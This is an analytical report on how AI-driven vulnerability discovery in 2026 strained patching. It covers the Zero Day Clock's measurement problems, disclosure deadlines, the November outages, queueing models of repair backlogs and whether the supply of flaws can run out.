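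The October emergency over PHP shows how quickly attackers now respond. *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the rush to update websites was in its second day on October 22. That same day, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. That count doesn't show how many sites were breached, and one attacker with a script can make many attempts. But the attacks had already begun, so anyone waiting for the next maintenance night to update could be targeted before then.

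### What the Zero Day Clock counts

The best-known measurement of attackers' speed is the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig. On July 23, 2026, it showed the first attack coming an average of 8 hours before a flaw was disclosed. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, gives averages of 21.5 days after disclosure for 2025 and almost two months for 2024, and concludes that the window between disclosure and attack has closed. Geenens works for Radware, which sells defenses against attacks.

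According to an older description of its method, the Zero Day Clock calculates:

time to exploit = date of first known exploit − date NVD published the flaw

The time to exploit is negative if the exploit came before the NVD entry. Suppose attackers used Pictor's flaw on June 3 and NVD published its entry on June 8. The time to exploit is minus 5 days, and the Clock labels the flaw a zero-day. But the volunteers had released a fix on June 1, so the attackers used an N-day. Fixes usually come out before the public notice, so this could happen often. Geenens takes a zero-day rate above 80% to mean that four in five exploits targeted unknown or undisclosed flaws. Some of those flaws probably already had a fix, but we can't tell from the rate how many.

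The Zero Day Clock discards the lowest and highest 5% of each year's values before averaging the rest. StackHawk, a security vendor, correctly argues that this prevents a handful of extreme cases from producing the negative figure. But it doesn't solve a bigger problem with recent years, which is that slow attacks have not happened yet. Suppose NVD publishes eight flaws on June 1. Attackers had used four of them 10 days earlier, and will first use the other four 90 days later.

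average on July 23 = −10 days

average at the end of the year = (4 × −10 + 4 × 90) ÷ 8 = +40 days

In July the Clock can include only the four early attacks. StackHawk does mention that 2026 is a partial year. The same effect may explain a chart that Tom's Hardware describes, in which none of the current year's exploited flaws were first exploited more than six weeks after disclosure, compared with about 24% of the previous year's.

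The chart's early figures are probably too high. The median was 771 days in 2018 and fell to 84 days by 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*, a critique on jericho.blog, points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. Neither CISA's list nor VulnCheck existed yet, so an attack that year might have entered the data only when somebody listed it years later. The critique also criticizes the Clock for not defining "working exploit", a term that security companies use in several ways.

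The average covers only flaws that are known to have been attacked, which make up less than 1% of the catalogue. Attackers often choose flaws they can use before anyone is ready, so "minus 8 hours" is not the time a defender has to install a typical fix.

Attackers have very likely become faster, but by less than the Clock indicates. A fairer comparison would track each year's flaws for the same period, such as 90 days. AI can't have caused most of the decline in the median, which had already reached zero by 2023, before any AI agent had publicly found an exploitable flaw in widely used software.

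Older figures from Google are more useful for the hospital because they measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its fix is released. StackHawk quotes them as 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These must be shares of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited, since attackers exploit very few flaws overall. An organization that installed every fix within a week would have been in time for about 70% of these exploited flaws. One that took 105 days, like the hospital, would have been too late for more than half.

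### Deadlines put pressure on maintainers and expose users

A researcher who reports a flaw privately has to decide how long to give the maintainer before publishing it. Without a deadline, the maintainer can leave the flaw unfixed for years, while anyone else who finds it can exploit it. If the deadline is too short, some maintainers will miss it, and attackers will learn of the flaw before there is a fix.

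The right deadline depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. If that chance is one in a thousand each day, it adds up to about 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30 days, so a shorter deadline gains little. If it is one in a hundred, it adds up to about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines from January, mainly because others may find the same flaws, and adds that models can now help write the fixes.

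The new rules change more than the deadline itself. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, instead of 30. It will also wait less time between a patch and the full technical details. The table compares its rules with the ones Google Project Zero adopted in 2021:

| | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | Google Project Zero |
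|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

If a maintainer fixes a serious flaw on the last permitted day, the details become public after 60 days under Anthropic's new rules and after 120 under Project Zero's. Project Zero can grant 14 extra days to a maintainer who is nearly finished. In July 2025, it began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, giving the product and the deadline but no technical details. It did this to warn companies that build the software into their own products that a fix was coming. With AI, such a notice carries a risk, because attackers also learn from it which program to search.

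*Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that some serious flaws have already remained unfixed past a 90-day deadline, so a 30-day limit looks hard for many projects to meet. Anthropic will agree on a longer timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

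Pictor's volunteers took 28 days, so they would have met the new deadline. The hospital would still have been worse off, because Anthropic could have published the full details on July 1 instead of July 16, and the viewer's manufacturer had no update until July 20. A disclosure deadline pressures the maintainer but has little influence over a manufacturer that uses the maintainer's software, whose customers are exposed for longer.

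### The price of hurrying

Large companies have responded to the surge by hiring. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in roughly 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to fix flaws that models such as Mythos had uncovered. They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff. *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen* (Colliander, 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few hospitals or water companies could afford.

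More fixes also mean more chances to break something, even if each is tested as carefully as before. Suppose one fix in a thousand causes a failure. An organization that installs 100 fixes a month, roughly the number Microsoft released in late 2025, has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. With 1,400 fixes, as in October 2026, the chance is about 75%. No organization uses every product that Microsoft repairs, so the actual risk is lower, but it still rises with the number of fixes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

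### Which of the November outages came from patches

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several banks, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Hendrix and Faler wrote on November 18 that the outages suggested the rush to patch was itself breaking things. The explanations published since then support this for only some of them:

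| Outage | Reported cause | Connection to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| NSA internal network | Systems failed to restart after PHP patches | Confirmed by the intelligence director |
| Bank of America | Security patching, according to its chief executive | Stated, without technical details |
| JPMorgan Chase | "Software bug" | Suspected |
| Apple | Internal update | Unknown |
| Microsoft 365 | Defect from a July update, exposed by heavy load | None reported |
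| FAA | New router and fiber-optic line | None |
| Workday | Backup systems wrote to live databases | None reported |
| United Airlines, Marriott | Not explained | Unknown |

The clearest case is the NSA, whose classified network broke down for three days about four weeks after the PHP emergency began. The agency had recommended critical patches for PHP in an October advisory (NSA, 2026). *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources. Four weeks is not especially fast, so the failure may have had more to do with old or complicated systems than with haste.

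The evidence about the banks comes mainly from people describing the cause in general terms. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) repeats a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that Wall Street executives had blamed the outages on attempts to fix flaws found by AI. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini the same about "banking outages". *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then said publicly that real-time security patching was causing the recent glitches. A chief executive should know the cause, but may also prefer to blame security work because it is more flattering than admitting an ordinary mistake.

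JPMorgan Chase has been less specific. It blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware, in a statement reproduced in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). A patch could have introduced or exposed that bug, but the statement doesn't mention one. On November 18, before Moynihan's remarks, Hochstein reviewed the reports on nine outages and found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching only for the NSA.

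Microsoft's failure was the largest. It lasted almost 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) explains that a July update, meant to fix an earlier problem, had left a defect in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds that the defect did no visible harm until North American use peaked while maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the Teams app had moved to the same servers. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overwhelmed those too.

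Microsoft did not describe the July update as a security patch. It released the update gradually over several weeks, then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware that was less prone to it. A slower rollout would probably not have helped, so this outage is poor evidence that rushing updates causes failures.

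The FAA grounded flights because of a network failure that had nothing to do with vulnerabilities. The agency's contractor, L3Harris, told reporters that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fiber had made this worse, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The network filled with more messages than it could handle. The head of the FAA gave Congress a similar account on December 1, blaming a new router connected to a flawed fiber line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

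Officials described the outages more carefully than many headlines did. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Clayton calls them separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", a description that covers both the FAA's router and the NSA's patches. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, objected that nobody had fully explained what happened.

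The timing may be mostly coincidence. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about services, counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that large outages happen a little more than once a week on average, but happened four times that week. If they came at random at a rate of 1.1 a week, about one week a year would have four or more. Downdetector had recorded two even busier weeks in the previous year. Outages therefore cluster somewhat more than chance would predict, but November's cluster was not unique.

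In October, Microsoft released its record batch of fixes and website owners around the world rushed to update PHP, yet Downdetector recorded a quiet month. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that patches were already bringing down many large services. However, Downdetector doesn't identify what causes an outage, and it would miss the failure of a classified network.

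## When does a backlog of flaws grow without limit?

A backlog is a queue, and the simplest model of a queue needs only two rates. Arrivals (a) are the confirmed flaws that reach a project each month. Capacity (μ) is the number its maintainers could fix in a month if another flaw were always waiting. Over the long run, the backlog stays within bounds only if:

a < μ

A project that can fix 30 flaws a month and receives 20 will keep up. If it receives 35, its backlog grows by 5 a month and reaches 300 after five years.

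Waits become long before arrivals reach capacity. Reports come in bursts and some repairs take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when maintainers have time to spare on average. In the standard textbook case, with random gaps between reports and one repair at a time, the average time from report to fix is:

wait = 1 ÷ (μ − a)

If 20 flaws arrive each month and 30 can be fixed, the wait is a tenth of a month, or three days. With 29 arrivals the wait is one month, and with 29.9 it is ten months.

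Little's law connects the wait to the backlog:

backlog = arrivals per month × average wait in months

In a simple queueing model where a project can fix 30 flaws a month, the average backlog is 2 flaws when 20 arrive each month and 29 when 29 arrive. Little's law states that the average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a flaw stays open. It holds for any order of repair and any pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue is stable. A project that receives 20 flaws a month and always has about 60 open therefore takes an average of about three months to fix each one.

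The wait in Little's law covers every flaw, including those still open. Companies usually publish the average repair time for only the flaws they have closed, and this average can improve while the backlog grows. If a company fixes 40 of 100 flaws within five days and never fixes the other 60, its average is at most five days. Aggarwal and Singh, in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, describe this pattern on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In the year to March 2026, reports rose by 76% and monthly fixes fell by 46%. The backlog of validated flaws grew more than 21-fold, yet the mean repair time dropped by about 80%.

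HackerOne's figures may exaggerate both trends. If it grouped flaws by the month they were reported, the latest months would contain only quick fixes, just as the Zero Day Clock's latest figures contain only quick attacks. And if it counted the backlog from zero at the start of the year, adding the same number of unfixed flaws each month would have made the backlog 12 times as large in the last month as in the first.

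### Why faster search brings a surge and not a permanent flood

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds the flaws that nobody has found yet. Call their number U. Developers introduce new ones at a rate of η a month. Searchers find a share λ of the hidden flaws each month, and AI multiplies that share by k. If no flaws disappear in other ways, such as when someone deletes old code, then:

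change in U per month = η − kλU

Only a fraction θ of the finds are real and worth fixing, so the maintainers' queue receives:

a = θkλU

In the short run, before U has changed much, a large enough k will overload any team. The long run is different, because searching uses up the hidden stock. As U shrinks, the same effort finds less each month, until finds equal introductions:

kλU = η, so U = η ÷ (kλ)

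Searching ten times faster leaves a tenth as many hidden flaws, but whatever the search speed k, the number found per month returns to η, the number developers introduce per month, because searchers cannot keep finding more flaws than developers write. If every flaw found is worth fixing, the backlog grows forever only when η is greater than μ, the number maintainers can fix per month.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition with a model in which each flaw stays hidden for a random time and then joins a repair queue. If every flaw is found sooner, each joins the queue earlier, but the number joining per month stays the same in the long run.

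### A project with 1,000 hidden flaws

Suppose a project has 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month, searchers find 2% of them, developers add 20 more, and maintainers can fix 30. Every flaw found is worth fixing. Without AI, the number of hidden flaws stays constant because searchers find 20 a month, as many as developers add.

The 2% is realistic. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 11 open-source projects. According to TU Darmstadt's summary, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, flaws stayed in the code for an average of four years before someone found and fixed them. The average was about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. The overall average of four years corresponds to about 2% a month.

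Any k above 1.5 overloads this team at first, since 1.5 × 2% × 1,000 = 30. With k = 10, searchers initially find flaws at a rate of 200 a month. The hidden stock falls toward 100, and arrivals after t months are:

a = 20 + 180e^(−0.2t)

The extra arrivals halve about every three and a half months. If the maintainers work at full capacity as long as anything is waiting, the backlog is:

B = 900(1 − e^(−0.2t)) − 10t

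The backlog peaks near 705 after about 14 months, when arrivals have fallen to 30 a month, and clears after about 90 months. Recovery is slow because 20 new flaws keep arriving each month, which leaves capacity for only 10 old ones. Doubling the total capacity to 60 quadruples the capacity for old flaws to 40. The backlog then peaks near 400 and clears after about 22 months.

| Search speed (k) | Capacity per month | Peak backlog | Month of peak | Cleared after |
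|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 77 | 17 | 40 months |
| 10 | 30 | 705 | 14 | 90 months |
| 100 | 30 | 959 | 3 | 99 months |
| 10 | 60 | 399 | 8 | 22 months |

Raising k from 10 to 100 delays the recovery by only nine months, because the slower search already finds nine-tenths of the stock. Adding repair capacity shortens the recovery far more than slowing the search does, unless the search is very slow.

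The total number of flaws, hidden and known, falls from the start. When the backlog peaks at 705, about 150 flaws are still hidden, so the total is 855, down from 1,000. Before AI, the maintainers could fix 30 flaws a month but had only 20 to work on. Whether users are worse off during the surge therefore depends on how much more dangerous a flaw becomes once it is reported. A reported flaw can leak or pass its disclosure deadline unfixed, but an attacker with the same AI can also find a hidden one.

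Suppose developers add 35 flaws a month instead of 20. Without AI, the number of hidden flaws would grow and discoveries would rise with it. After about four and a half years, discoveries would pass the 30 a month that maintainers can fix. With k = 10, they exceed that limit at once. In both cases the backlog eventually grows by 5 a month. Faster search makes this project's backlog start growing years earlier, but it grows without limit because developers add more flaws than maintainers can fix.

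### When the surge might not end

Faghani's result depends on η staying constant, but AI may raise η. If AI tools help developers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, η in the example rises from 20 to 40, and the project, with its capacity of 30, can never catch up.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI permanently multiplies the rates at which flaws arrive, attacks occur and repairs are made by the same factor. The model doesn't include a stock of undiscovered flaws that could run out. With a factor of four, the backlog stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If repair doesn't speed up, they rise to 13.23. These results make sense if AI makes developers introduce four times as many flaws. If AI only finds existing flaws faster, the model treats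 a temporary surge as permanent.

Repairs can introduce flaws too. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a study of JavaScript projects in which fixes had introduced new flaws in 90% of the projects. That is not 90% of fixes, and even one bad fix would put a project in that group. If a share p of fixes each add one new flaw, the long-run number of repairs needed per month becomes:

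η ÷ (1 − p)

With η = 20 and a capacity of 30, the project can tolerate any p below one-third. In the Linux kernel, p is probably much lower. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that the changes that introduced flaws typically touched three files and added 94 lines, while most fixes were small. But the study covers fixes made before the rush of 2026.

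The surge could also fade more slowly than Faghani's equation implies. It treats all hidden flaws as equally easy to find, whereas in practice searchers find the easy ones first. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a different curve:

finds per week = C × t^(−α)

Here C is the initial rate, t is the number of weeks, and α measures how quickly searchers run out of ideas. Simple fuzzing has an α between 2 and 4, so it soon finds few new flaws. For the outsiders in a bug-bounty program, α is about 0.4, so the weekly rate halves by about week 6, again by week 32, and a third time by about week 181. If AI searches more like those people than like a fuzzer, maintainers should expect reports to keep arriving long after the peak. The curve can't hold forever, because with α below 1 it implies an infinite number of flaws.

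### Fixing the serious flaws first

Maintainers rarely take reports in the order they arrive. If they always fix serious flaws first, the backlog of serious flaws stays limited as long as fewer of them arrive than the team can fix. Suppose 40 flaws arrive each month, 8 of them serious, and the team can fix 30. It fixes the 8 almost immediately, then 22 of the other 32. The backlog grows by 10 minor flaws a month without limit, but no serious flaw waits long, so a growing total does not prove that the danger is growing.

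Fixing serious flaws first works less well in a surge. In the worked example with k = 10 and a capacity of 30, the team could fix every serious flaw promptly if no more than 15% of finds were serious, since 15% of 200 is 30. In the public catalogue, about half of the flaws published in 2026 had a high or critical rating. If half the finds are serious, a team that fixes only serious flaws still has a backlog of about 200 of them after seven or eight months, and needs 22 months to clear it.

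Severity is also an imperfect guide to what to fix first. Faghani recommends considering whether attackers can reach the flaw, whether an exploit exists and how important the machine is. Aggarwal and Singh report that the share of critical flaws that companies resolved on HackerOne fell from over 83% to under 40% in the year to March 2026. These data may also overrepresent quick fixes, but the drop suggests that giving critical flaws priority did not keep all of them out of the backlog.

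An overloaded organization can also stop working on part of its queue. Forkast reported that in April 2026 the managers of NVD, the US vulnerability database, moved all entries from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. The active queue stays bounded because it no longer counts these entries, but they still lack the details NVD normally adds, and anyone who relies on those details has to find them elsewhere.

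### When sorting reports takes time away from fixing them

Someone has to assess the reports before the team can repair the worst flaws first. Faghani assumes that this assessment becomes less reliable under load:

triage quality = 1 ÷ (1 + γ(load − 1))

Load is the number of flaws that arrive divided by the number the team can assess properly. Quality stays at 1 until load exceeds 1, and γ sets how steeply it falls after that. If 200 flaws arrive and the team can properly assess 50, the load is 4, and with γ = 1 quality falls to a quarter. Faghani doesn't derive this formula from observations of real teams, and says that other formulas with the same general shape behave similarly.

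In the formula, overload makes people worse at choosing which flaws to repair but doesn't reduce how many they can repair. That is too optimistic for a project like curl, where the same few people assess and fix. Suppose the team in the worked example has 120 hours a month, and each flaw takes an hour to assess and three hours to repair, which gives the capacity of 30 flaws a month. If the team insists on assessing every report before it repairs anything, it can assess 120 a month, but with k = 10 it will fix nothing for about six and a half months, until it catches up with the assessments. It could instead finish each flaw before opening the next report and keep fixing 30 a month, but it would not know whether the unread reports included a worse flaw.

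### From a backlog to exposure

A backlog of 700 flaws that each wait a week is less dangerous than one of 100 that each wait two years. To capture this, Faghani calculates a window for each flaw:

window = time to repair − time attackers need to build an exploit

If building an exploit takes longer than the repair, the window is zero. At the hospital that used Pictor, 133 days passed between the report of the flaw and the installation of the repair. If attackers had needed 90 days to build an exploit, the window would have been 43 days. If AI had let them build it three times as fast, in 30 days, the window would have been 103 days, even though the hospital took just as long.

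Exposure is the sum of these windows over all unfixed flaws. Faghani gives more weight to easily exploited flaws and to flaws on important machines, then divides by triage quality. Without those adjustments, and if attackers had an exploit as soon as each report arrived, the sum would equal the area under the backlog curve. In the worked example, that area is about 36,000 flaw-months at a capacity of 30 and 5,700 at a capacity of 60. Doubling capacity therefore cuts total exposure by more than five-sixths, although it reduces the peak backlog by less than half.

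This measure ignores hidden flaws, so a project that never searched its code would have no exposure at all. Cosandal and colleagues avoid the problem by counting from the moment a flaw enters the code:

average life of a flaw = average time hidden + 1 ÷ (μ − η)

In the worked example without AI, a flaw stays hidden for 50 months on average and then waits three days for repair. With k = 10, once the surge is over, a flaw stays hidden for 5 months on average and again waits three days. On this measure, faster search eventually makes users much safer, though it creates a backlog first.

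Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who each attract others until the maintainers fix the flaw. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the spare repair capacity, μ − η. In their example, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare capacity is 0.20, which gives an expected 34 exploits per flaw. Doubling both sides' abilities raises these rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Repair is then easily fast enough, but discovery is too slow, so the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

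The infinite result depends on assuming that the number of attackers can grow without limit, and it disappears in a second version of the model in which attackers lose interest. The shift from slow repair to slow discovery as the bottleneck is more useful, because it shows that a project with plenty of engineers but few people looking for flaws could make itself less safe by refusing AI search for fear of a backlog.

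### What Faghani's simulation found

Adding up the windows of flaws in connected systems can understate the danger, because an attacker who takes over one machine can use it to reach others. Faghani ran simulations on invented company networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k between 1 and 10. As k rose, the backlog grew, and attackers took over more of the network and needed less time to take over a fifth of it, weighted by importance.

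Faghani then compared remedies at k = 8 in a network dominated by hubs, a few systems that connect to very many others. One doubled repair capacity. Another weakened every link by 60% through segmentation, which means limiting the connections between systems.

| Remedy | Unfixed flaws per system | Risk | Steps until attackers held a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
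| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of compromise more than faster repair alone in hub-dominated networks. The results at k = 8 show the opposite. Risk, measured as the compromised part of the network weighted by importance, was 0.657 with doubled repair and 0.828 with segmentation, a difference far larger than the error margins of about 0.01. Adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered risk only slightly further. Faghani reran this comparison after changing the model, so the abstract may describe an earlier version.

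These results are a poor guide for a real company choosing among the remedies. Every number in the simulation is invented, as Faghani acknowledges. Attackers also held a fifth of the network within about two and a half steps out of 70 under all three remedies, so much of the damage happened before a backlog had time to build up. The remedies might rank differently in a network that attackers take over more slowly.

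### How well the models match real queues

In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) tested whether a queue model can reproduce real backlogs. Their data were more than 4,000 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz found in open-source projects, and several years of security tickets from a large logistics company. They used the opening and closing dates to reconstruct how many items were open at each time. They then divided the record into periods in which the queue behaved consistently, and searched for the number of workers and the total repair rate that best reproduced the backlog in each period.

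The simulated backlogs matched the real ones well. For the open-source flaws, the match was about as close as that of a simulation that reused the actual gaps and repair times. Repair times were "heavy-tailed", meaning very long delays were much more common than the textbook queue assumes. Yun and colleagues show that such delays make a backlog's ups and downs last a long time, so a real project could take longer to recover from a surge than the smooth curve in the worked example suggests.

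The company's own records allowed a harder test, because they included its staff numbers and output:

| Period | Staff, estimated / actual | Tickets resolved per day, estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 129 / 120 | 33.7 / 33.1 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 107 / 106 | 32.9 / 23.6 |
| April 2020 onward | 107 / 103 | 13.9 / 15.4 |

Etcibasi and colleagues claim an accuracy of 91 to 96%. Most of these estimates are that accurate, but the estimate of daily output for the middle period is 39% too high.

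The test also provides little evidence about overload. The researchers removed tickets that nobody had resolved, which are the ones that matter most in a growing backlog. They ended the record in early 2025, just before weekly incidents surged from around 100 toward 500. Many tickets weren't software flaws, and a spike in 2019 came from staff locked out of encrypted computers. The repair rate fell from 33 tickets a day to about 15, but this may only mean that fewer came in, since a team that keeps up closes tickets only as fast as they arrive.

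The companies that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing provide a better test of whether repairs slow down when more flaws are found. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of them with Chinese firms that could not use the model, and found that access more than doubled the number of flaws the 13 companies disclosed. Mosk measured repair times using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing companies took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

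These companies could therefore fix flaws faster when they needed to, because they either had engineers to spare or moved them from other work. Mozilla did something similar when it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 (cited in Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). But Mosk could observe only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, which excludes any still waiting to be fixed. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while access added only about 470 disclosures a month. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be the limit for the undisclosed flaws.

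Volunteer projects can't expand in the same way. Pesoli and colleagues point out that AI makes it easier to find flaws and prepare fixes, but each genuine flaw still takes more of the maintainer's own time. In many open-source projects, μ is therefore the rate at which a few people can review changes.

Spare capacity in one project is also little help to another. Suppose two projects can each fix 30 flaws a month, and one receives 50 while the other receives 5. Together they can fix 60 flaws a month and receive only 55, yet the first project's backlog grows by 20 a month.

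### The numbers nobody has measured

The most important unknown is η, the rate at which developers introduce flaws. Nobody has measured it for a large program, because a flaw is recorded only when somebody finds it. Faghani suggests estimating it from how often a project releases new versions and how many defects turned up after earlier releases. That would measure the rate at which people find flaws, which can be far below η while undiscovered flaws accumulate and far above it during a surge of discoveries.

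The hidden stock U is unknown for the same reason. The four-year average lifetime gives a rough value for λ, but it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true discovery rate is probably lower than 2% a month. The multiplier k is just as hard to estimate. Flaws should be found sooner as k rises, but *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), the study of 11 projects, reports in its abstract that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory flaws. Either fuzzing raised k less than its reputation suggests, or lifetimes vary too much for the effect to show.

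Researchers know more about θ, the share of finds worth fixing, but estimates vary with who judges the finds. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, while curl's maintainers classed 11% of one batch as vulnerabilities. Nobody has published a measurement of γ, the harm that overload does to triage. A project learns its true capacity, μ, only when it has more work than it can do, so most projects will get their estimates of μ during the surge.

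## Will the supply of flaws run out?

The surge in reports will end only if searchers find hidden flaws faster than developers add new ones. Security researchers argued about whether this was possible long before AI could search code. Schneier (2014) set out the two positions in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* If flaws are sparse, every repair removes a significant share of what attackers could find, and maintainers can eventually fix most of them. If flaws are dense, attackers and defenders mostly find different ones, so a repair does little to hinder attackers.

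### Sparse or dense

In a 2014 talk that Kill Screen reproduces, the security researcher Dan Geer said that removing one flaw is a clear improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and make them public. But he said some web applications were already so large that only machines could have written them, and he could not tell how machine-made flaws would change that view.

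Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so people often find the same ones at about the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two researchers independently found it within days of each other.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposes a third answer. Flaws are sparse in a program that many people study, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, so fixing them improves that program's security. But the world contains an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. This answer fits the evidence better than either extreme, and it implies that the supply could run out in one program but not in another.

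Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that modern software always has more flaws to find. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program ever does some particular thing, such as leak a password. So no tool can list every flaw in every program. But the theorem allows proofs about individual programs, and engineers have written such proofs for small ones. It also has no bearing on how much the next flaw costs to find. If each remaining flaw in a program cost $10 million to find, few attackers would look for one.

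Spring also points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on its owner's rules. A server that tells anyone on the internet where to find a website has a vulnerability if its owner meant it only for one office, but not if the owner meant it for the public. Putting unchanged code to a new use can therefore create a flaw. Spring would put more effort into distributing fixes quickly and building systems that withstand attacks.

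### What happened as programs aged

If a program's flaws are running out, people should find fewer of them each year. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for such a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He counted the flaws found in each quarter after release and fitted a line to the counts. None of the four had a statistically significant trend, so he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate.

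Rescorla used the size of the stock to limit how likely it is that anyone else will find a given flaw:

chance of rediscovery ≤ flaws found during the program's life ÷ all flaws in the program

If a program has 1,000 flaws and people ever find 50, the chance is at most 5%. Rescorla then asked whether someone who finds a flaw should report it. Reporting leads to a public fix, which lets attackers go after everyone who is slow to install it. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw too. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

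chance of rediscovery × (damage before publication + damage after) > damage after

If the two kinds of damage are equal, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance that someone else will find it is above 50%. Few people in security accept Rescorla's advice to keep quiet, but the formula shows how much the decision depends on that chance. If AI makes rediscovery likely, Rescorla's argument supports reporting.

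Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They studied 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years and used the code's history to date each one. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68% of these original flaws, which leaves roughly 40. The decline was slow, and half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

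The two studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year, while Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. He also relied on a public database that often left out older affected versions. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers are unusual in having long put security first. Their result therefore shows that a determined team can reduce the stock of flaws, but not that most teams do.

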